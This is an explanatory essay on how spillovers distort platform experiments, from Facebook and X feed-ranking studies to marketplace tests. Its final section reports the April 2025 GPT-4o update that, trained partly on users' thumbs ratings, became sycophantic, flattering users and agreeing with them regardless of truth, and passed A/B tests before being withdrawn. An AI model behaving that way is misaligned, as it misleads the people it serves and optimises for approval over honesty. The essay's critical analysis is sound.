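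The people who complained had their own interests at stake, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but this was after the clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could explain the increase. Divisive topics were prominent on Facebook a year after the change, but Nieman Lab cautions that they might have become prominent regardless of the algorithm.

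Many news outlets saw only modest effects. Cornia, Sehl and colleagues (2018), in *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, followed 12 European news organizations, whose interactions on Facebook fell by 9% on average. Interactions fell by almost a third at *Le Monde* but rose at *The Times* of London. Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe, in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, analyzed two million posts by 32 Australian outlets and found diffuse effects that they could not attribute to the ranking change alone. Both studies mainly counted posts, interactions and traffic, so they provide little evidence about whether the posts became angrier.

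### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Friends can create a spillover even if no publisher changes anything. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. They asked first about deactivating alone, then about deactivating when all the other participating students at the same university had also been offered money to do so. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, themselves included.

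| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if the others are asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user is therefore $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok, but would be another $55 worse off as the only one without it, for a total loss of 24 + 55 = $79. In the formula, T is now 1 for a student who uses TikTok, with d = 55 and e = −79. The middle row shows that an account is worth less when fewer fellow students have one, so d isn't really constant.

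A study that pays individuals to quit measures only the quantity in the first row. The nine-year experiment on Facebook ads valued the service this way, so it couldn't show whether users would prefer a world without Facebook.

The students were putting a price on a mass deactivation that had not happened yet. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram users put the chance of that at about 45%. Around half of the people who started the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. Users also disagreed in ways the averages don't show, since 60% of the TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46% of the Instagram users would.

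Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, which should do much less harm to people who don't use them. People again valued the apps less when asked about everyone quitting rather than quitting alone, but the value stayed large and positive. So the method doesn't automatically turn a positive value negative. Part of the fall for TikTok may still come from something other than exclusion, such as a general wish that people spent less time on their phones.

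### Competing for the same hotel rooms

In a marketplace, customers affect one another by buying things that are in short supply. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2023) illustrates this with two customers and three hotels, each with one cheap room and one expensive room. Algorithm 1 lists hotel A first and algorithm 2 lists it last. If both customers get algorithm 1, the first books A's cheap room. The second finds only the expensive one and books it half the time, so A gets 0.75 bookings per customer on average.

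In an A/B test, the other customer sees hotel A at the bottom of the list and usually leaves its cheap room free. Algorithm 1 then gets 0.94 bookings per customer from hotel A. Across all three hotels the test gives algorithm 1 a score of 1.56 bookings per customer, against 1.42 when everyone has it. (Customers in this example can book more than one room.)

This spillover does not cancel out, because customers who get the same algorithm compete for the same rooms. The experiment's result depends on the share of customers who get each algorithm, and a company can detect this dependence by varying the share.

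Goli and colleagues found such a change on a hotel booking site, which tested an algorithm called Genesis in experiments in 2014 and 2015. When the site gave Genesis a much larger share of traffic, its click rate fell by about 11% from one day to the next. Two other algorithms in the same tests showed no similar drop. Click rates fell by about 44% for hotels that Genesis ranked very differently from the algorithms running alongside it, compared with 7% for the rest.

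The site never gave Genesis to everyone, so Goli and colleagues had to estimate how it would do at full scale and could not check their estimates against a real launch. They trained a model on cases where a hotel's rank under Genesis was close to its average rank across all the algorithms in the test. Demand for such a hotel during the test is already similar to what it would be after a launch. By this estimate, the experiment before the increase overstated Genesis's clicks by 15% and its bookings by 28%.

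These percentages apply to Genesis's total clicks and bookings, not to its lead over another algorithm. Two good rankings may differ by only 1% or 2%, so a 15% error in one total could easily make the worse ranking look better, unless the other total is wrong by a similar amount. Besides limited room supply, possible causes include hotels changing their prices and Genesis learning from clicks on the other algorithms' results, as in the earlier cases of shared training data.

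Auctions make the competition more direct. Goli and colleagues cite an eBay email campaign in which recipients won more auctions, partly by outbidding people who didn't get the emails. If the emails led recipients to win ten more auctions and the other group to win ten fewer, the groups would differ by 20 wins even though eBay had sold nothing extra. In the actual campaign, interference between bidders could make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two.

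### Turning ranking off for a few users

In February 2018, Facebook nearly turned off ranking for 0.05% of its users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from leaked documents. Engagement dropped significantly, users hid 50% more posts, and posts from Facebook groups rose to the top. Facebook also made more money, because users scrolled past more ads.

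The 0.05% without ranking were still using a network shaped by everyone else's ranking, so their results don't show whether a social network with no ranking at all would be worse for its users. In the formula, let T be 1 for a user with ranking and keep d = +2 and e = −3. With ranking on for almost everyone, a typical user is at d + e = −1 and the few without ranking are at e = −3, so in the test, removing ranking lowers a user's outcome by 2 points. Removing it for everyone would raise the outcome by 1 point, from −1 to 0.

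squidgetx, in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, describes an internal test like this at an unnamed social media company. Publishers who know that an algorithm will filter their posts can publish huge amounts of mediocre material at little cost. Users who lose the filter get all of it at once. squidgetx thinks it unlikely that so much of this material would exist if the platform had never had ranking.

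That is plausible, but the spillover could also go the other way. A feed that puts the newest posts first rewards whoever posts most often, so publishers might produce even more. The test can't distinguish these possibilities. Munger makes the same objection in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* to the much larger feed experiments during the 2020 US election, which could not change the platform's history or its effects on creators.

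### Assigning whole groups and markets

A company can measure more of the spillover by giving the new version to everyone in some groups and to nobody in others. If w is the fraction of the spillover that stays inside a group, the difference between treated and untreated groups is d + w·e. With d = +2 and e = −3, the difference is −1, the correct value, when groups contain the whole spillover. When they contain half of it, the difference is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. In this example, the sign is correct only if the groups contain more than two thirds of the spillover.

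Kuaishou tested the same change to video sharing twice, once by assigning individual users and once by assigning clusters of people who interact. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) judges the clusters by how much of the sharing took place between people in the same arm of the test. But clustering friends can't keep a publisher's response within one arm if the publisher writes for the whole country.

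Facebook came closer to that in October 2017, when it split the news feed in two for users in six countries, including Bolivia, Serbia and Sri Lanka. One feed had posts from friends and family, and the other had posts from publishers and companies. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*, reports that Facebook dropped the idea after a few months because users said they didn't want two feeds. Local publishers had a reason to adapt, which they wouldn't have had in a 1% test. But six countries are a very small sample, and The Next Web (2018) suggests that the lack of warning affected the result, since few users there seemed to know what had happened to their feeds.

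Assigning whole groups to a treatment gives less precise estimates than assigning individuals. The same is true of tests of recommendation algorithms that assign clusters of similar users. As a rough rule, Brennan and colleagues treat each cluster as a single observation. A less pessimistic approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. For a million users in 100 cities of 10,000 people, with ρ = 0.01, the margin of error is about ten times as large as in a test that assigns individuals. If the individual test could detect a 0.5% effect, the city test could detect only an effect of about 5% or more. Larger groups keep more of the spillover within each group, but they leave fewer groups to compare.

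Companies can also vary the share of users treated from group to group. Suppose 25% of users in some cities get the new ranking and 75% in others, and the spillover stays within each city. In the example, users without the new ranking are at −0.75 in the first cities and −2.25 in the second. Raising the share by 50 percentage points lowers their outcome by 1.5, so e = −3. Comparing users with and without the new ranking in the same city still gives d = +2.

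In two-sided randomization, a marketplace randomizes sellers as well as buyers. It might show a discount badge only when a treated buyer looks at a treated listing. If the badge only moves sales between sellers, treated buyers will buy less from the untreated listings than untreated buyers do. Goli and colleagues point out that the design works for changes to individual listings but not for a ranking, which orders the whole list at once.

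A staggered rollout launches the new version in one region after another, in random order, and compares regions that have it with regions still waiting. It suits a company that has already decided to launch everywhere. The comparison ends when the last region joins, so if the rollout takes two months and publishers need a year to adapt, the company will miss most of their response.

### Cluster trials and adolescent mental health

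The same problem affects the debate over whether social media has harmed teenagers' mental health. Many randomized trials have asked people to quit or cut back for a few weeks, and sceptics argue that the small effects are evidence against social media being a major cause of the decline since 2012. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials test a different claim. They measure what happens when one person quits for a short time while everyone else stays, but the people who blame social media are concerned with what happened when most teenagers joined and stayed for years.

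Felton compares this with one person giving up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. A teenager who quits may still see posts on friends' phones or pick up the friends' anxieties. Friends may also spend less time together in person, and news outlets may have become more negative for everyone. Felton's definitions, slightly simplified, are:

- local effect = average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
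- global effect = average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Y is a person's depression score. The first number in brackets is 1 if researchers encourage that person to quit, and the second is 1 if they encourage everyone else. In the formula above, the local effect is d and the global effect is d + e.

To get closer to the global effect, Felton recommends cluster trials, such as ones that encourage whole schools to stay off social media. But students at different schools may still influence one another, and many participants may drop out or ignore the request. Felton cites a 2026 cluster trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) appears to describe the same trial, an Indonesian experiment with 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals.

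Only about 33% of participants' peers in that trial deactivated when asked. If spillovers grow in proportion to the share who quit, a trial like this captures about a third of them. Suppose quitting alone improves a teenager's mood by 1 point and everyone else quitting adds 3. An individual trial would measure 1 point, a cluster trial with one-third compliance would measure 2 among those who quit, and the full effect would be 4.

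Felton's argument shows that small effects in individual trials are compatible with a large effect of mass adoption, but not how large the spillover is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that the near-zero results of social media trials may often be an artefact, because spillovers generally make such trials understate the effect. Trials understate it only if the spillover has the same sign as the direct effect. If quitting social media helps one teenager, but a whole class that quits loses its main way of keeping in touch, an individual trial will overstate the benefit.

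New laws may provide better evidence. Mathai's *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* describes the first three months of a rule meant to keep children under 16 off high-risk platforms. Felton suggests using such age limits to study large-scale effects, but warns that the methods for doing so are most credible over short periods. Many under-16s may also get around the rule.

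### Evidence that spillovers can be small or helpful

A spillover reverses the sign of an effect only if it opposes the direct effect and is larger. Some spillovers reinforce the direct effect. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to show people more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) used German newspapers' print editions as a comparison and estimated that the newspapers posted about 30% more substantive political news after the changes. A test on a few users would have missed this increase and understated the benefit. Most people would also welcome the drop in slant that Shen found in 2022.

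Effects don't always spread between friends. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) reviews Facebook's voter turnout experiments. A banner encouraging people to vote also affected close friends of those who saw it, but messages in the news feed did not affect friends. Many of the changes companies test are also much smaller than the ones described here. Publishers have no reason to respond to a slightly different button, and they may not find a slightly better match between viewers and videos worth their attention.

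So for most small changes, interference will probably affect the size of the result more than its sign. But the high agreement between short and long tests at Netflix is not evidence for this, because both results came from the same randomized groups. Any spillover that reached all members equally would have cancelled out of the comparison at both two weeks and two months.

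## Switching feed ranking off at Facebook and on at X

In 2018, Facebook nearly turned off ranking for a few users and measured clicks, hidden posts and ad revenue, so the test couldn't show whether ranking affects political attitudes. Two later experiments measured those attitudes. In 2020, researchers switched ranking off for some users of Facebook and Instagram and found no detectable change in their attitudes. In 2023, another team switched ranking off for some users of X (formerly Twitter) and on for others. Switching it off had no detectable effect there either, but switching it on moved people toward more conservative opinions.

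Removing a ranking algorithm may change nothing even if introducing it had an effect. The results from X are some evidence for this, although they could also have another explanation.

### Three months of chronological feeds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the 2020 experiment with outside academics. Guess and colleagues published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Iyer (2023) summarizes the design in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In August 2020, adult users in the United States saw an invitation to take part at the top of their feeds. The researchers asked those who accepted to complete five surveys, then randomly assigned them to the usual ranked feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The chronological feeds ran from September 24 to December 23, covering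 the end of the presidential campaign, the election on November 3 and the weeks of dispute that followed.

People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, liked and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share of uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

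The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. They also did not differ significantly in polarization on issues, knowledge of the election or whether they said they had voted. Two companion experiments on Facebook's feed also found no measurable effect on polarization. One removed all reshared posts, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

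The participants were not typical users. In the experiment on reshared posts, 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. Guess and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the wider population in ideology, number of friends and days of use, but volunteers may differ from other users in ways the weights don't account for.

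Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short for attitudes to change, and that the United States may differ from other countries. They also noted that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends posted and shared. This is a spillover like those in the previous section.

### The control group's feed changed too

The control group was supposed to have Facebook's normal ranking. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to that ranking during the experiment. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and meant them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news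 views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

One of the experiment's main findings, reported by Guess and colleagues, was that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This suggested that Facebook's ranking protected users from misinformation, but because of the change, some of that protection may have been temporary.

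By a rough calculation, Facebook's normal ranking, without the emergency changes, would still have shown people 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. During the experiment, the ranked feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes cut the ranked figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76 ≈ 78 without them. If they cut it by 24% only after election day, for 51 of the 91 days, it would have been about 68.

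This calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of misinformation around the election could have exaggerated the drop. The measures also differ slightly, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with at least two reports against them.

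Guess and colleagues replied that the objection concerns whether their results generalize to other periods, not whether the results are valid. They are right about the comparison between the two groups. Both lived through the same election and people were assigned at random, so the difference between the groups correctly estimates the effect of replacing the ranking Facebook was running at the time. But most readers wanted to know about the ranking Facebook runs in an ordinary month, and Guess and colleagues accept that the experiment may not show that.

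The objection also weakens the result on attitudes less than the result on misinformation. By cutting untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, the emergency changes probably made the two feeds differ more in this respect than usual, yet attitudes still came out the same.

Bagchi and colleagues present the episode as a failure of temporal validity, Munger's term for whether a result holds at a later time. The standard treatment in a drug trial's control group is usually the same substance from one year to the next, but "Facebook's algorithm" refers to a different system every few weeks, and Facebook doesn't have to tell anyone when it changes. The timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve the feed only for the duration of the study. Bagchi and colleagues also used data that Facebook has not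 updated since 2022, so repeating their analysis would be difficult.

### Four groups of X users

X lets users choose between two feeds. "Following" is chronological and shows only accounts the user follows, while "For you" is ranked and adds posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a final survey.

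At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Participants were randomly assigned to a feed regardless of which one they had been using, so the study contains two experiments. One tests the effect of switching ranking on among people who began with the chronological feed, and the other tests the effect of switching it off among people who began with the ranked feed. The table gives the raw results for three questions, about which policy issues people consider most important, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

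| Feed before and during the experiment | People | Priorities shared with Republicans | Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched to ranked | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked, stayed ranked | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, switched to chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

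Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching ranking off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is not statistically significant.

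A small sample doesn't explain why switching ranking off had no significant effect, because that experiment had three times as many people as the one on switching it on. The P value of 0.45 for switching off implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a swing back of 0.12. The gap between the measured effect of switching off and an exact reversal is also nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments.

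Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, and Gauthier and colleagues estimated these effects precisely. The polarization results were therefore the same on X and Facebook. The opinions that changed on X were about particular policies and events, which may be easier to change in seven weeks than party loyalty. The changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

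### How an effect could outlast the ranking

To see what the ranking promotes, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Posts by news organizations changed the most, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%.

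A ranked feed can still affect what people see after they switch back to a chronological feed, because they keep following the accounts they found through it. For example, when the ranked feed shows people posts by an activist they have never heard of, some of them follow that activist, whose posts then appear in their chronological feed too.

Suppose a person's opinion on the conservative index is

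opinion = aR + bF,

where R is 1 while ranking is on and 0 while it is off. F is 1 if the person has followed new accounts because of a ranked feed, and 0 otherwise. Someone who gets ranking for the first time goes from R = 0 and F = 0 to R = 1 and F = 1, so the effect of introducing ranking is a + b. Someone who then loses it keeps the accounts and goes to R = 0 and F = 1, a change of −a. If a is 0 and b is 0.12, introducing ranking moves the index by 0.12 and removing it does nothing, which is the pattern on X. An experiment that only removes ranking can't detect b, however large it is.

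The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Among people who began with the ranked feed, the figure was about 10% whether or not they switched. In a smaller sample, people who had switched ranking on had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't.

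But followed accounts are probably only part of the explanation. An extra 3.7% of people followed a conservative account. If they alone produced the average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations (0.12 / 0.037), which isn't believable. This calculation leaves out people who already followed conservative accounts and may have added more, and the 3.7% is an imprecise estimate. Still, opinions can also last without reinforcement from the feed, as when someone who has come to believe that an investigation is unfair goes on believing it without seeing more posts about it.

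Nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and then off again. The evidence that the effect persists comes from combining two groups, one that followed more accounts when ranking was switched on and another that didn't unfollow accounts when it was switched off. T-invariant introduces *Social Networks*, its interview with Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, by claiming that users' views shifted "irreversibly". Zhuravskaya herself describes a "ratchet effect" but says that the experiment was not designed to measure very long-term effects, and that the team can't say how long this one lasts. A second stage could have tested persistence directly by returning a random half of the users newly given ranking to the chronological feed for another seven weeks.

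### Did the two groups differ from the start?

The other explanation is that the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, while most of the others had probably kept the default. Those who began with the chronological feed were on average 1.5 years older, and were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%).

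The results on X could arise without any lasting effect of ranking. Perhaps ranking sways people who like to choose their own sources, because they react strongly to posts they didn't ask for, and has never affected people who keep the default. Switching it on would then change the first group and switching it off would not change the second, as happened on X.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this as far as their data allowed. They reweighted each group to match the other in age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed, and the people they predicted were likely to choose it didn't respond differently from the rest. The measured differences are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But people can also differ in ways no survey recorded, and Gauthier and colleagues name the desire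 for control as one possibility.

If the effects of ranking last, everyone who has recently had it should give similar answers, and only people who stayed on the chronological feed should differ. The table shows this pattern, with the last three rows close to one another on all three questions and the first row further away. But the two groups differ in age, education and probably much else, so their average opinions could have ended up at similar levels by coincidence.

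Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. If its effects never faded, switching it on again should have changed little. Perhaps the effects fade after a few years, or perhaps the 2023 ranking promoted different accounts from earlier versions.

The cleanest test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other on the day they join. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of reactions from outside researchers, Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the study can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform.

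### What X can tell us about Facebook

Everyone in the 2020 Facebook experiment was already using a service with a ranked feed. In terms of the formula, the experiment measured a but not b, so its null result is equally compatible with a large effect and with no effect when Facebook introduced ranking. The X experiment therefore weakens an argument that Facebook's ranking is politically harmless, but it gives no direct evidence that the ranking has changed anyone's politics.

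Experiments in which people leave Facebook offer some indirect support for persistence, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. These experiments also removed friends' messages, groups and everything else on Facebook, so they can't show that ranking was responsible.

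The X result may no longer apply, because both the algorithm and the users have changed since the experiment ended in September 2023. That was less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company and about ten months before he endorsed Trump. Whether the result still holds depends partly on why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Zhuravskaya says the study can't show whether Musk intervened deliberately or the system promotes whatever keeps people on the site.

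If the effect comes from ranking for engagement, its direction could change with what people find engaging. Walter Quattrociocchi, another researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, expects that the same kind of ranking could favour other political positions in other countries. If the effect comes from the owner's preferences instead, it could change as soon as the owner changes the code. Earlier research found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which suggests that his preferences aren't the whole explanation.

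### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

The X experiment lasted seven weeks. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a slanted recommender under closer control by building a website that looked like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, in sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

In the first three experiments, each participant watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to four times. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. The researchers asked participants their opinions a week before the session and again immediately after it.

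The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Most of the differences in opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small and came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives' opinions more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderates who began with a conservative video moved by 0.05. A fourth experiment, instead of letting people choose, showed them a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. It didn't substantially change attitudes either.

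Liu and colleagues defend their short sessions by arguing that in comparable persuasion experiments, the median participant saw the material for only 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments found strong effects. This is a fair answer to the objection that nobody could change their mind in 23 minutes. Their own data also support it, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative.

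The weaker point is that the recommendations changed people's choices only slightly. With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Over four choices, that is a difference of a quarter to a half of one video per person. If a slanted feed has the same small influence every day, a single-session experiment would probably not detect it.

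Participants also used the site only once, so the experiment left out a process that may have mattered on X, in which the accounts people discover shape what they see a month later. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small groups of vulnerable people. But their results are evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers.

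### Random posts for two million people in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much longer experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. Kalra calls it TipTop to protect its identity. From February 10 to the end of 2023, TipTop replaced the personalized feeds of 1% of its users, about two million people, with random posts in their own language. The platform's terms of service allow such tests, so the users didn't know about the experiment and hadn't volunteered for it, which avoids the selection problem of the Facebook study.

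Kalra analyzed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, those shown random posts spent 35% less time on TipTop than the control group. They saw 27% fewer posts that software classified as "toxic", meaning rude or abusive. Much of this content was aimed at India's Muslim minority. But they shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, because they were more likely to share the ones they did see. The people who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment cut their viewing the most, and they reported spending more time on other apps.

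After the experiment, Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 people across both groups and found no difference in political attitudes. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points. On X, the differences on the three questions in the table were between 4.7 and 7.4 points. Kalra would probably have noticed if removing personalization had shifted attitudes by about as much as introducing ranking did on X, but could have missed a shift of two or three points.

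TipTop's users rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't explain this null result. They mostly browse a "trending" feed, which the algorithm normally personalizes. Kalra concludes that people have largely fixed tastes and look for content that suits them, whatever the platform shows. In Kalra's model, a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of such posts by only 0.16%.

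However, the model assumes that tastes are fixed, and it infers them from what people saw before the experiment, when their feeds were already personalized. If a year of personalized recommendations had given someone a taste for toxic posts, the model would treat that taste as the person's own. The experiment shows that tastes persisted after personalization stopped, but not where they came from. Many participants also spent more time on other apps, which presumably kept personalizing their feeds.

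Kalra extrapolates from 1% of users to estimate that giving everyone random posts would have cost TipTop about four million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. Kalra expects little spillover from such a small test, but the estimate leaves out how creators would respond if every feed became random.

### Six months of different rankings

Platforms can also replace a ranking instead of removing it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts for 9,386 people as they scrolled. One ranking promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable, and another added news from reliable sources.

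Averaged over the five versions, affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

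Removing Facebook's ranking left affective polarization unchanged, but the six-month study by Stray and colleagues shows that a different ranking can reduce it. The study doesn't show that the effect grows over time. An earlier experiment on X, which Stray and colleagues cite, reduced polarization by 2.1 degrees in ten days by moving hostile political posts down the feed. The reduction after six months was smaller, but the two studies changed different things, so the difference doesn't show that the effect fades.

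Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured "equilibrium effects", because users take about three months to adjust to a change and most participants had longer than that. This is a narrower meaning of equilibrium than the one used here, because the participants' friends, news publishers and politicians had no reason to adjust. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if platforms adopted such rankings for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. They may well be right, but the experiment didn't test this.

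### Individuals and a whole society

None of these experiments can show how a country's politics would differ if its social networks had never ranked their feeds. Each changed what some individuals saw in a country where most other people kept their ranked feeds. The candidates in the 2020 election had also planned their campaigns for ranked feeds.

Belén Laspra, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that about 21% of American adults say they use X, but that journalists and politicians are among its most prominent users. They repeat what they read there in newspapers and parliamentary debates, where it reaches people who have never had an account and people in the control group of any experiment.

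Multiplying the shift of 0.12 standard deviations by the number of X users therefore wouldn't give the platform's effect on American politics. The result would leave out everyone whom X affects through other people. Gauthier and colleagues also measured the shift only in people who had chosen to avoid the ranked feed, and the effect may not be the same for the tens of millions who have long used it.

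## The GPT-4o update that passed its user tests

The experiments on Facebook and X changed which posts people saw, but other people had written the posts. A chatbot writes its own answers, and its developer can train it on users' reactions to them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in A/B tests. Three days after releasing it to all users, OpenAI began to withdraw it because it was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they were right.

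### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's models first learn from examples of good answers and then go through reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides the weight of each signal.

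The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is a matter of judgment.

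Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy, so the managers had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the favourable results, and they launched the update.

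*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions of the update on users, who preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

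The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including a response that praised the business potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, from late March. That version had problems too, as it was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic.

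### Missing measurements and short tests

OpenAI gave two explanations that call for different remedies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account a few days later, it put more emphasis on the lack of a sycophancy evaluation and on A/B tests without the right signals. If the tests were too short, the same ratings would have become unfavorable to the update after a few more weeks or months, but longer tests might not have helped if they measured the wrong thing.

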